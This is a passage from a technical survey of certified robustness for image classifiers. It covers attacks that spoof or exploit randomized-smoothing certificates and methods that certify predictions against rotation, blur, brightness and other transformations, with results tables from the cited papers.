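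| Random half of all pixels | 33 | 90 | 5 |

In untargeted attacks, changing a random half of the pixels worked as well as changing the salient regions. The salient-region mask seems to help with targeted attacks, though the difference is six images against one. Its main benefit may be appearance, because a change that ends at the edge of an object is harder to spot than one scattered over the whole picture.

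Vo and colleagues showed online workers a GhostCert image and a Shadow Attack image and asked which looked more natural. The nearly 50 valid participants chose GhostCert 74% of the time at a budget of 2, 69% at 4, and between 58% and 62% at budgets of 6 to 10. They compared the two attacks without seeing the original image, so the result supports the claim that GhostCert's changes are less visible than the Shadow Attack's, but not the description of them as imperceptible.

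### Forcing the classifier to abstain

An attacker who cannot obtain a certificate for the wrong label may still stop the classifier from answering. A smoothed classifier abstains when it cannot show that one label wins more than half of the noisy copies. With 1,000 copies and a permitted error rate of 0.1%, it abstains whenever the leading label wins less than about 55% of the copies. Cohen and colleagues warned in 2019 that a change slightly smaller than the certified radius can push the vote close to an even split.

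In Vo and colleagues' targeted tests, failed attempts often ended in abstention. The table shows the percentage of GhostCert images on which the single ResNet-50 abstained.

| ℓ2 budget | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 84 | 8 |
| 4 | 20 | 68 | 12 |
| 6 | 16 | 52 | 21 |
| 8 | 4 | 38 | 34 |
| 10 | 2 | 45 | 45 |

At σ = 0.5, the smallest budget made the classifier abstain on 84 of 100 images, all of which it had certified before the attack. The Shadow Attack without a norm limit caused abstentions on 27%. At σ = 1.0, a budget of 2 was probably too small to move most images near a boundary, and abstentions became common only as the budget grew. By comparison, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 4% of unaltered ImageNet images at σ = 0.25 with 1,000 copies.

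A rule that rejects every input below a required radius makes this easier for the attacker. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2022) points out that such run-time checks also flag inputs whose predicted label has not changed. Suppose the rule requires a radius of 0.5. An attacker limited to changes of 0.5 cannot alter the label of an image with a radius of 0.7, but can move it to within 0.2 of the boundary, where the rule rejects it. Only images with a radius of at least 1.0 are safe from this attack. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, at most 37% of the images were classified correctly with a radius that large.

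An attacker who can tamper with training can also plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a small mark on the picture. In *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021), adding the mark lowered the share of certifiable MNIST digits by up to 85 percentage points, while the network seemed normal on unmarked pictures. If a person reviews the pictures on which the network abstains, the attack only creates work, but a vehicle that must act on the answer may have no such fallback.

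### Using certificates to make smaller attacks

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, used certificates to attack the classifier in a different way. Their two-stage attack looks for the smallest change that gives the image a wrong label with any certificate above zero, so it belongs with ordinary norm-bounded attacks.

The attack starts from an image with the correct label and a certified radius r. No step shorter than r can change the label, so the attack takes a longer one. Once it reaches a wrong label, it moves back towards the original image. The certificate now applies to the wrong label, so any step shorter than the new radius keeps that label. If the attacked image is 1.5 away from the original and has a radius of 0.3, the attack can move to a distance of just over 1.2 and keep the wrong label. It then calculates a new certificate and repeats the procedure.

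The table compares this attack with PGD on smoothed ResNet-18 classifiers at σ = 0.5. The last two columns show how far the attacked images lay beyond the certified radius, as a percentage of that radius.

| Data | Success, new attack (%) | Success, PGD (%) | Median ℓ2 change, new attack | Median ℓ2 change, PGD | Beyond radius, new attack (%) | Beyond radius, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
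| MNIST | 90 | 91 | 2.02 | 2.17 | 82 | 96 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91 | 92 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 56 | 72 |
| ImageNet | 63 | 82 | 1.14 | 2.05 | 127 | 211 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the certificates made the changes 7% to 10% smaller at the same success rate. The attack was also several times faster, taking 0.53 seconds per CIFAR-10 image compared with 2.17 for PGD. The ImageNet comparison favours the new attack because the medians cover only successful attacks. The attack failed on 37% of the images, so the medians probably exclude the hardest ones.

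The aims of this attack and GhostCert conflict, because the size of a change is always at least the sum of the certified radii of the original and attacked images. As the attacked image moves back towards the original, its certified radius shrinks towards zero. A defender who checks the radius would find such an image suspicious, but would consider a GhostCert image with a radius of 1.23 safer than most photographs.

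Cullen and colleagues conclude that a system should release only its label and keep the certificate and the probabilities secret, since anyone who knows the noise level σ can calculate the radius from the probabilities. This would slow down an attacker who sees only the outputs, but one who has the network's weights and σ can still calculate the certificates. They also found that a rough estimate of σ was enough for their attack to beat the others, and they left testing secrecy as a defence to later work.

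### What a deployer may conclude

Both Ghiasi and colleagues and Vo and colleagues correctly stress that their attacks do not invalidate any theorem. A spoofed certificate does not lower a defence's certified accuracy, because the attacked image lies outside the ball around the original. Researchers can therefore still compare defences by certified accuracy, which is an important use of certificates.

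They can calculate it, however, only because they know the original image and its correct label. A deployer who receives a picture of unknown origin knows neither. For that picture, a certificate with label c and radius R′ shows only that either the classifier would also have given the original the label c, or the attacker changed the image by at least R′. The deployer cannot determine from the certificate which of these happened, or whether c is correct.

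Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, illustrate the gap between certification and accuracy with a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same label, with a probability of 0.75 under noise. At σ = 0.5, its certified radius is 0.34 for every possible picture, although it is right only 10% of the time on ten equally common classes. The certificates alone would not reveal this low accuracy, which a test with known labels would show immediately.

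*Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposed rejecting any input with a small robustness radius. It observed that correctly classified images tend to lie deep inside their class, while standard attacks stop soon after crossing the boundary. On a small MNIST network, a threshold of 0.01 in the ℓ∞ norm rejected 95% to 100% of attacked images from three standard attacks and 75% of the unattacked images that the network misclassified. It also rejected 3% of the correctly classified digits. On CIFAR-10, the radii did not separate correctly classified images from those produced by FGSM, the simplest attack.

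This filter relies on the attacker not aiming for a large radius, but the Shadow Attack is designed to produce one. With smoothing on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a radius threshold of 0.5 would probably reject more unaltered images than attacked ones, judging by the averages and spreads in Ghiasi and colleagues' table. On ImageNet at the same noise level, the threshold would work better against the Shadow Attack, but GhostCert's larger radii remove much of that advantage. None of these studies tested the two attacks against Liu and colleagues' own filter, which uses exact or interval-like bounds on small networks.

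A higher threshold forces the attacker to make a larger change. If a deployer accepts only radii of at least r, the change must have a norm of at least r plus the original image's radius. But r cannot exceed the largest radius that smoothing can return, which is a little under 4σ even with 100,000 copies. At σ = 0.5, the strictest possible rule would guarantee a change of about 2 plus the original radius. Such a change can be very hard to see in an ImageNet picture, and the rule would also reject nearly all legitimate inputs.

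In their position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a deployer gets. Yet a missing certificate is weak evidence of an attack, since smoothed classifiers also abstain on ordinary pictures. They also warn that the word "guarantee" may lead deployers to drop other precautions. This is plausible, but they offer no data on how deployers read certificates and call for research on the question.

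A certificate is most useful to a deployer who has an independent reason to believe that attackers can make only small changes. A large enough radius then shows that the classifier gives the altered image the same label as the original. Someone who can upload any file is not limited to small changes. Certificates for rotations or brightness shifts cover more kinds of change, but they too prove only that the label stays constant under those changes. An attacker who first uses some other change to make the classifier mislabel the picture could therefore still obtain a certificate for the wrong label.

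## Certificates from random transformations

Smoothing with pixel noise gives a certificate for pixel changes. To get a certificate for brightness changes, a defender can randomise the brightness instead. Li and colleagues developed this idea as transformation-specific smoothing (TSS). *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) also develops it.

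To label an image x, the program draws one random number β, adds it to every pixel value, runs the base classifier f, and repeats this with fresh numbers:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + β) = c), where β comes from N(0, σ²).

Now suppose an attacker has already brightened the picture by b. The program receives x + b and classifies copies of the form x + b + β. Two brightness shifts add up to one, so the attack only moves the centre of the random shifts from 0 to b. Cohen and colleagues' proof works out how far the label probabilities can change when the centre of a normal distribution moves, so it applies here without alteration. The prediction holds for

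|b| < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

With σ = 0.2, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the limit is 0.1 × 2.56, or about 0.26. On a 32 × 32 colour image, a uniform shift of that size has an ℓ2 norm of about 0.26 × 55.4 ≈ 14. Smoothing with pixel noise at the same σ, pA and pB would certify an ℓ2 radius of only 0.26.

The certificate covers only a single line through the space of images, so it doesn't apply if the attacker brightens half the picture or adds a little grain to a uniform shift. The calculation also ignores clipping. Once bright values reach the maximum of 1, two successive shifts are no longer equivalent to a single combined shift.

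### When two changes equal one

Li and colleagues call a transformation φ resolvable if applying it twice always has the same effect as applying it once with some other parameter:

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γα(β)).

Here α is the attacker's parameter, β is the defender's random one, and γα(β) is the single parameter that replaces them. γα must also be smooth and one-to-one. If γα(β) = α + β, the transformation is additive and the brightness proof also applies. Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours using bell-shaped weights, is additive in the square of its radius, so a blur of radius 3 followed by one of radius 4 equals a blur of radius 5.

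They treat shifts as additive too, as long as a mirror image of the picture's edge fills the gap. As described, this can't be exact. If a row of pixels 1, 2, 3, 4 moves one place to the right with a mirrored fill, it becomes 2, 1, 2, 3. Moving it back gives 1, 2, 3, 2, because the 4 has left the frame. Shifts would add exactly if pixels that left one side of the picture came back in on the other.

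Contrast and brightness together are resolvable but not additive. In TSS, the transformation is e^k(x + b), and two in a row give

e^(k1 + k2) · (x + b1 + e^(−k1) · b2).

The attacker's contrast change k1 therefore rescales the defender's random brightness b2, so doubling the contrast halves b2. Li and colleagues calculate how far this rescaling can lower the winning label's probability, then use the lowered value in the formula for the certified range.

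The defender can also choose the distribution of the noise. A blur radius is never negative, so the noise does not have to be symmetric. On all three datasets, exponential noise gave a larger average certified range for blur than uniform or one-sided normal noise of the same variance.

### A certificate for a colour function

Gamma correction raises every pixel value to the same power γ, which makes it a functional perturbation with one parameter. Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, certify it directly. Two corrections multiply, since (x^γ)^β = x^(γβ). They draw β from a Rayleigh distribution, a lopsided curve over positive numbers, scaled so that its median is 1. The label then holds for

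√(log pA / log ½) < γ < √(log(1 − pA) / log ½).

At pA = 0.9, the range of powers runs from 0.39 to 1.82, so a mid-grey value of 0.5 may become anything from about 0.28 to 0.76. Another method is to take logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition, and use normal noise. Rayleigh noise gave better certificates for powers well below 1, which brighten the picture.

Gamma correction keeps every value between 0 and 1, so it avoids clipping, but rounding still causes errors. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels per channel, and rounding after the attacker's correction means that the two powers no longer multiply exactly. Muravev and Petiushko measured the resulting ℓ2 error on CIFAR-10 and estimated that it stayed below 0.22 for 90% of images when the powers were between 0.71 and 1.33. When they added pixel noise to each randomly corrected copy to absorb this error, certified accuracy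 fell sharply. Most work on certified transformations ignores rounding, which makes the results look better than they should.

They also tested the same kind of network trained on gamma-corrected images but not smoothed, and its measured robustness was almost the same as the smoothed classifier's. In this case, smoothing added a proof of the robustness that training had produced.

The additive theorem should also cover the hue shifts of Hosseini and Poovendran, because two successive hue shifts are equivalent to one shift by their sum. It does not directly cover ReColorAdv, because composing two of that attack's lattice functions does not generally produce another function on the same lattice. The attack's 16,384 stored colours would also need far more noise dimensions than a single power does.

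### Why rotation breaks the proof

Rotating an image by 15° twice does not give the same pixels as rotating it by 30° once, because each rotation mixes neighbouring pixels through bilinear interpolation and adds blur. If an attacker submits a rotated image and the program rotates it again at random, the copies therefore differ from those it would have made from the original. The proof requires the two sets of copies to be the same images, with only the distribution of angles shifted.

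If an attack is confined to a norm ball, a large enough certificate around the attacked image also covers the original. Fischer and colleagues point out that this fails for rotation. Rotating the attacked image back by the same angle yields a blurred copy of the original, and a certificate for that copy does not strictly apply to the original.

### Covering the path of a rotating image

For rotation and scaling, Li and colleagues give up random transformations and return to pixel noise. As an image turns from −30° to 30°, it traces a path through the space of images. Their method covers this path with ℓ2 balls:

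1. Choose N evenly spaced angles and rotate the original image to each.
2. Run ordinary smoothing with pixel noise on each rotated image. All of them must receive the original's label. Keep the smallest certified radius, R.
3. Calculate M, an upper bound on the ℓ2 distance from any rotation in the range to the nearest sampled one.
4. If M is smaller than R, every rotated image lies inside a ball on which the label is constant.

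The difficult step is the third, because there are infinitely many angles between two samples. The program places n finer angles in each gap and measures the squared distance to the sampled images at each. To control what happens between the finer angles, it uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the squared distance can change as the angle changes. Across a gap of width w, the squared distance cannot exceed the average of its values at the two ends plus L · w. For rotation, L adds up, over all pixels,

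2 · (distance from the centre) · (largest colour difference nearby) · (largest colour value nearby).

Pixels far from the centre travel further per degree, and their travel matters only where neighbouring colours differ.

The finer angles take little computation because the program only has to rotate the picture, whereas each of the N coarse angles can require 10,000 runs of the network. On CIFAR-10, with 556 coarse angles and 200 finer ones in each gap, calculating M took under two seconds on ten processes. The program also saves time by moving to the next angle as soon as the radius at the current one clearly exceeds M, and by stopping work on the image at the first angle that fails.

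The method blacks out everything outside the largest centred circle so that pixel values don't change abruptly as the corners enter and leave the frame. This leaves the classifier about 79% of a square image.

### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

Li and colleagues tested 500 images from each dataset. All figures in the next table are percentages of images classified correctly. The adaptive columns give the lower of the results for PGD and an attack they call Random+.

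| Change | Data | TSS, certified | TSS, random attack | TSS, adaptive attack | Undefended, random | Undefended, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, squared radius up to 16 | CIFAR-10 | 63.6 | 65.8 | 65.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Blur, squared radius up to 36 | ImageNet | 51.6 | 52.8 | 52.6 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| Shift up to 20 pixels | CIFAR-10 | 80.8 | 86.2 | 86.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Shift up to 100 pixels | ImageNet | 50.0 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 46.6 | 46.2 |
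| Brightness ±40% | CIFAR-10 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 87.4 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| Brightness ±40% | ImageNet | 70.0 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 19.6 | 18.4 |
| Contrast and brightness ±40% | CIFAR-10 | 82.4 | 86.0 | 85.8 | 21.0 | 9.6 |
| Contrast and brightness ±40% | ImageNet | 61.4 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Rotation ±30° | CIFAR-10 | 63.6 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 21.6 | 21.4 |
| Rotation ±30° | ImageNet | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.8 | 40.0 | 37.0 |
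| Scaling ±30% | CIFAR-10 | 58.8 | 67.2 | 67.0 | 51.6 | 51.2 |
| Scaling ±30% | ImageNet | 26.4 | 37.4 | 36.4 | 50.0 | 49.8 |

TSS succeeds most clearly on brightness changes. Random brightness changes reduced the undefended ImageNet network's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8% according to the paper's text, or 19.6% according to its table. TSS certified 70.0% accuracy, and no attack reduced accuracy below 70.4%, so the certified bound is nearly tight. The defended network was 72.2% accurate on unaltered images, only about two points below the undefended one.

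TSS's results look much worse for rotation and scaling on ImageNet, where the undefended network beat it under both scaling attacks and under random rotation. The cause is the pixel noise, which left the rotation defence only 46.2% accurate on unaltered images, 28 points below the undefended network. In return, the defence's accuracy is certified on 30.4% of the images. The undefended network's 37.0% is only its accuracy under these particular attacks, and a fine grid search might lower it.

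Noise strength affects the two kinds of proof differently. For rotation on ImageNet, certified accuracy was 9.8% at σ = 0.25, 30.4% at 0.5 and 20.0% at 1.0. For shifts of up to 100 pixels, it was zero at σ = 20 pixels, although the classifier was 70.0% accurate on unaltered images. It was zero because the cap of a little under 4σ is less than 80 pixels at that noise level. At σ = 40, certified accuracy rose to 55.4%.

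A certificate for exact rotation does not cover a rotation with one pixel changed. Li and colleagues therefore also certified rotation combined with a brightness shift of up to 20% and tiny pixel changes, with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.05. On ImageNet, the undefended network's accuracy under adaptive attack was higher than the certified accuracy for rotation alone (37.0% against 30.4%), but lower for the combination (14.0% against 26.6%).

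"TSS: Transformation-Specific Smoothing for Robustness Certification" also tested classifiers trained for blur, shifts, brightness and contrast on fog, snow and other corruptions that the certificate does not cover. At the strongest corruption level on CIFAR-10, TSS was 67.4% accurate, AugMix 65.6% and the undefended network 53.9%. On ImageNet, TSS was less accurate than AugMix (21.9% against 25.7%).

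Certifying one ImageNet picture took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds. It also required the original picture, because the distances in the third step are measured from it. TSS can therefore measure how robust a classifier is on a test set, but a deployer who receives only a rotated picture cannot run the calculation.

### Certifying a picture that has already been turned

Fischer and colleagues keep the random rotations and add a second layer of smoothing inside them. For each randomly rotated copy, pixel noise keeps the classifier's output constant under ℓ2 changes of up to E. If the interpolation error, the difference between rotating twice and rotating once by the total angle, is smaller than E, both pictures get the same label and the additive proof holds again. The nesting takes a lot of computation. On MNIST, 200 rotations with 10,000 noisy copies each require two million network runs per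 digit.

The certificate then depends on finding E. The quickest option is to ignore the interpolation error, which gives a heuristic defence without a certificate. On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 30°, this defence kept 85% accuracy on attacked images, compared with 26% for the network alone. However, the attack picked the worst of 100 random angles for the unsmoothed network, so an attacker who targets the vote might do better. Engstrom and colleagues tried a smaller vote, which hardly protected an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, though their attacker could shift images as well as rotate them.

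Alternatively, the defender can estimate E from training images before deployment. The guarantee then holds only for the share of new images whose error stays below E, and covering a larger share lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, with rotations of up to 30°, certified accuracy was 12% when E covered at least 75% of images, 9% at 97% and 6% at 99%. These figures hold only against random attacks, because Fischer and colleagues used ten random angles in place of a full search over the attacker's angles, which took too long. Measuring E separately for each original test image gave 16%, again only against random attacks. The 30.4% for TSS holds against every angle in the range.

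The strictest option computes E from the received picture alone. Each pixel of a rotated image is a weighted average of four original pixels with values between 0 and 1, so its value limits the possible values of those four. The program intersects the limits from all the pixels and repeats this ten times to tighten them. In a worked example with angles between 23° and 26°, the first pass narrows one original pixel to between 0.73 and 1. The program then bounds the interpolation error for every original that could have produced the received picture.

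The classifier correctly labelled 82% of MNIST digits under the worst of 100 rotations of up to 10°, and for 81% the program proved that the unseen original would have received the same label. For shifts of up to one pixel, the figures were 75% and 59%. Deployers need this kind of guarantee, but it applies only if the attacker did nothing except rotate or shift the picture within the stated range. The original and the transformed picture can also share a wrong label, as with spoofed certificates.

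These figures are corrected, because the version published at the NeurIPS conference contained an implementation error. Fischer and colleagues thank two of the TSS researchers for pointing out a bug, and Li and colleagues thank Adel Bibi, who worked on the method described next, for finding one in TSS. The theorems still hold, but the certificates also depend on the code being correct.

### Random warps

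*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) smooths over flow fields. Each copy of the image gets a random displacement at every pixel, and the certificate covers every flow field whose ℓ2 norm is below the usual radius. This includes small enough rotations, stretches and the free warps of stAdv.

The warps have to be very small. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 60% at a radius of 2 pixels, but that radius limits the norm of the whole displacement field. If all 1,024 pixels move equally, each may move by only 2/√1024, or a sixteenth of a pixel. Shifting the whole image by two pixels gives a field of norm 2 × √1024 = 64. (The paper's own formula gives about 45, apparently by mistake, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that the general certificate covers only imperceptible warps.

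Their remedy is to use fewer parameters. Six numbers describe any combination of rotation, scaling, shearing and shifting, and eight describe a family of smooth, ripple-like warps. For the ripples, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80% at a radius of 0.2, though it is hard to say how a warp of that radius would look. With the six-number version, they certified 50.4% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10° combined with scaling of up to 20% and shifts of about 5 pixels.

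For rotations of up to 10° alone, they certified 39% of ImageNet images and 91.8% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 70.6% of CIFAR-10 images for TSS. But their attacker is weaker in one respect. The program adds its random angle to the attacker's angle and then resamples the original picture once, which avoids interpolation error. This fits an attacker who controls a setting in a simulator, but not one who uploads an already resampled picture, which the program would have to resample again. The networks and training also differed, so the 21-point gap on CIFAR-10 does not measure the effect of interpolation alone.

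### Blur that has no formula

Some changes have no convenient rule for composition. Defocus blur, zoom blur and pixelation are examples. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a surrogate network to imitate such a change:

τ(θ, x) = H(F1(θ) + F2(x)).

F1 encodes the strength θ of the change, F2 encodes the picture, and H turns the sum of the two codes into the altered picture. The defender adds noise of strength σ1 to θ and further noise of strength σ2 to the internal code. If F1 is linear, with matrix A1, the certified radius is

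R = (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)) / (2M*), where M* = the maximum of √(1/σ1² + D²/σ2²).

D measures the part of the change that does not compose, which is the difference between how the code responds when the attacker changes the strength and how it responds when the defender does. If D is zero, M* equals 1/σ1, which gives the familiar formula. With σ1 = 0.25, σ2 = 0.1 and D = 0.3, M* rises from 4 to 5, so the radius shrinks by a fifth.

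The surrogate is an approximation, so Hao and colleagues shrink the radius again, to R(1 − Aε), where ε bounds the surrogate's error and A is a constant that depends on the surrogate. The table shows their results in per cent.

| Change | MNIST, certified | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-100, certified | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack | CIFAR-10, undefended under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotational blur | 95.9 | 39.7 | 27.2 | 45.0 | 33.1 |
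| Defocus blur | 89.2 | 25.0 | 13.1 | 25.5 | 16.6 |
| Zoom blur | 93.9 | 44.6 | 14.2 | not reported | not reported |
| Pixelation | 87.1 | 45.3 | 30.2 | 49.2 | 38.2 |

No earlier method in the comparison could certify any of these changes. GSmooth was about five points worse than TSS on CIFAR-10 for rotation and scaling, where TSS has a purpose-built bound. Another weakness is that GSmooth's guarantee applies only if the surrogate's error stays below ε throughout the certified range, which is a stronger condition than a good match on sampled pictures.

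### Random failures and worst cases

Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, ask an easier question. If someone draws a transformation at random, how likely is it to change the label? Their method needs no smoothing at test time and works on any classifier that outputs probabilities. Let d be half the gap between the two highest probabilities for the original image, and let Z be the largest change in any probability after the transformation. If Z is smaller than d, the label stays the same. For any t > 0, the Chernoff-Cramér inequality gives

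P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E(e^(tZ)) / e^(td).

The program estimates the average from 200 random transformations and picks the t that gives the lowest bound. It repeats this 30 times, keeps the highest of the 30 bounds and divides it by 0.9 for safety. For rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network correctly classified 73.4% of images at all 20 tested angles. The method bounded the chance of failure below one in 10,000 for 71.0% of images and below one in ten billion for 64.6%.

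Counting failures would take about ten billion error-free trials to support the last claim. CC-Cert uses only 6,000 because it assumes that e^(tZ) does not vary too wildly around its average. A narrow band of bad angles violates this assumption, and 6,000 draws may all miss the band, making Z look small everywhere. There are signs of this problem in the published results. When scaling and brightness changed together, the method certified 10.4% of CIFAR-10 images at the ten-billion level for an ordinary network, but only 10.2% were classified correctly at every setting on a coarse grid. On MNIST, the figures were 13.4% and 13.0%. Unless the grid and the random draws covered different settings, a few certificates were wrong.

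Even a correct bound would not protect against an attacker, who can search for an angle that fools the classifier instead of drawing one at random. Pautov and colleagues say they do not analyse the worst case, and their bound suits accidental changes such as a camera tilting.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes smoothing as turning a gap between class probabilities into a deterministic guarantee. A smoothing certificate becomes probabilistic only when the program estimates those probabilities from a sample. The next table lists this sampling risk separately from the other conditions.

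| Method | What may go wrong by chance | When the interpolation error must be known |
|---|---|---|
| TSS, rotation and scaling | An unlucky sample (0.1% error level) | Before certification, from the original image |
| Fischer and colleagues, bound from training images | An unlucky sample (1%), or an image whose error exceeds E | Before deployment |
| Fischer and colleagues, bound from the received image | An unlucky sample (1%) | When the picture arrives |
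| DeformRS | An unlucky sample (0.1%) | Never, because the program resamples only once |
| GSmooth | An unlucky sample | The surrogate's error takes its place, and the defender needs a bound on it in advance |
| CC-Cert | A rare transformation, or a poor estimate of how rare it is | Never |

### Smoothing in learned spaces

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) adds noise to a network's internal representation instead of to the pixels. It studies classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as a bird's markings, and derive the label from them. One test adds Gaussian noise to the latent code. Another flips each concept with a fixed probability, which certifies that the label stays the same when up to a certain number of concepts are wrong. More frequent flips can raise that number but make the classifier less accurate, the same trade-off as with pixel noise. To turn a latent radius into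 a range of angles, a defender would still have to bound how far a rotation moves the code, much as TSS bounds how far it moves the pixels.

Brignac and colleagues vote over generated views of a vehicle and report that their method does not require tuning a noise level. Under the composition rule, a certificate for this method would require the views generated from an attacked picture to follow the same distribution as those from the original, apart from a known shift. This is not guaranteed when the generator has to invent the hidden side of a vehicle.

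## Computed bounds for rotation, scaling and shear

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* that a network could correctly label a picture rotated to a million evenly spaced angles between 0° and 90° and still fail somewhere between 30° and 30.00009°. Exhaustive testing proves robustness only when the attacker has a finite number of choices, such as shifts by whole pixels.

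Deterministic verification closes the gaps by computing, from the original picture and a range of angles, a region of image space that contains every rotated version. It then tries to prove that the network gives the right label everywhere in that region. The calculation doesn't rely on random noise, so it avoids the small chance of error in a smoothing certificate. It also applies to the ordinary network, which labels a picture in one run instead of thousands. As with interval bounds, a failed proof doesn't show that the network mislabels any rotated version.

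### Why separate pixel ranges are too loose

The simplest region gives each pixel its own range. Suppose that as a picture turns from 0° to 10°, one pixel darkens from 0.9 to 0.3 while its neighbour brightens from 0.3 to 0.9. The region contains every combination of values between 0.3 and 0.9 for the two pixels, including images in which both are dark or both are bright. No rotation produces these images, but the proof has to hold for them too. If a unit in the network adds the two pixels, the true sum might stay at 1.2 throughout the rotation, while the ranges allow any sum from 0.6 to 1.8.

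In practice the ranges are even wider, because computing the sine, the cosine and then the interpolation weights with interval arithmetic adds some excess width at every step.

Even a well-shaped region cannot cover a wide range of angles at once. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that when a verifier based on linear bounds certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies every mixture of them. An equal mixture of an upright "1" and a "1" lying on its side looks like a plus sign. If the network labels such a mixture differently, no single pass can certify the whole range, however robust the network is to rotation. Verifiers therefore split the range into smaller intervals and certify each one separately.

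### DeepG on a single pixel

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, which replaces each pixel's fixed range with two straight lines that depend on the angle. DeepG finds these lines in three steps, shown here with invented values for one pixel.

1. **Fit a line to samples.** The program rotates the picture to several angles and records the pixel's value p(θ) at each. Say it is 0.9 at 0°, 0.7 at 5° and 0.3 at 10°. Linear programming then finds the line that stays at or below every sample with the smallest average gap, which here is 0.9 − 0.06θ. This line touches the samples at both ends and passes 0.1 below the middle one. Between samples, the pixel's value could still dip below the line.
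2. **Bound the rate of change.** The residual is r(θ) = p(θ) − (0.9 − 0.06θ), and the line fails wherever r is negative. The program calculates a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much r can change per degree. It depends on how fast the pixel's source location moves through the original picture and how sharply the brightness varies there. Let L be 0.1.
3. **Shift the line.** The program cuts the range into ten pieces of 1° and calculates r at the middle of each. Say the lowest result is −0.01. No angle is more than 0.5° from the middle of its piece, so r never falls below −0.01 − 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.06. Lowering the line by 0.06 makes it sound, which means that 0.84 − 0.06θ ≤ p(θ) at every angle from 0° to 10°.

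Smaller pieces allow a smaller shift. To save time, DeepG splits only the piece with the worst bound, and repeats this until the shift is within a chosen tolerance of the smallest possible shift.

The same procedure gives an upper line, perhaps 1.06 − 0.06θ. The pixel's value then lies in a band 0.22 wide, compared with 0.6 for its fixed range. The band also moves with the angle, which helps when the network combines pixels. If the neighbour's value is always 1.2 − p(θ), its band runs from 0.14 + 0.06θ to 0.36 + 0.06θ. When the unit adds the two pixels, the angle terms cancel and the sum must lie between 0.98 and 1.42. DeepG passes the lines to DeepPoly, a verifier that carries linear bounds through the network much as CROWN does.

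### What DeepG could certify

Balunović and colleagues drew 100 test images per dataset and discarded those that the network misclassified before any transformation. The table gives percentages of the remaining images. The third column shows how many images an attacker could make the network misclassify with 100 random transformations.

| Change | Data | Fooled at random | Certified, pixel ranges | Certified, DeepG |
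|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±30° | MNIST | 0.0 | 7.1 | 87.8 |
| Shift up to 2 pixels each way | MNIST | 1.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 |
| Scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | MNIST | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.0 |
| Rotation ±10° | CIFAR-10 | 10.8 | 28.4 | 87.8 |
| Rotation ±2°, shear ±2% | CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 54.2 |

Shear slants the picture, as italics slant upright letters. Both methods used the same pieces and the same verifier, so the difference in their results comes from the pixel bounds. For the combination of four changes on MNIST, random search found no misclassifications, but DeepG certified only about a third of the images. It is unknown whether the other two-thirds are robust.

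DeepG bounds the whole transformation at once, which certified more images than deriving linear bounds for each arithmetic step and chaining them together. When Balunović and colleagues compared the methods on shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, DeepG certified 90% of images, the chained bounds certified 14%, and pixel ranges certified none.

The results also depend heavily on training. For shifts of up to two pixels on MNIST, DeepG certified 12.0% of images with an ordinary network, 20.2% after adversarial training on pixel noise, 46.5% after training on shifted images and 77.0% after both kinds of training. Noise training makes the proof easier because the excess width of the bounds acts like pixel noise on the network, but it does not by itself protect the network from such transformations.

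Larger networks took much longer to verify. ResNet-Tiny, with 312,000 neurons, was 83.8% accurate on CIFAR-10, and DeepG certified 91.1% of the network's correctly classified images for rotations of only ±2°. Verification took an average of 528 seconds per image, while computing the pixel bounds took about 25 seconds.

### Turning the transformation into network layers

Semantify-NN, the tool from Mohapatra and colleagues, represents the transformation as extra layers in front of the network. The combined network takes an angle or a hue shift as its input, so an existing verifier for norm balls can find the largest safe range for that number.

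This works well for colour because each of the red, green and blue values follows a few straight segments as the hue moves round the colour wheel, and a single layer of ReLU units reproduces these segments exactly. On a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the average certified hue shift was about 108°, and a grid search first found errors at about 118°. An average certificate therefore covers only some of the changes that Hosseini and Poovendran's colour attack can make.

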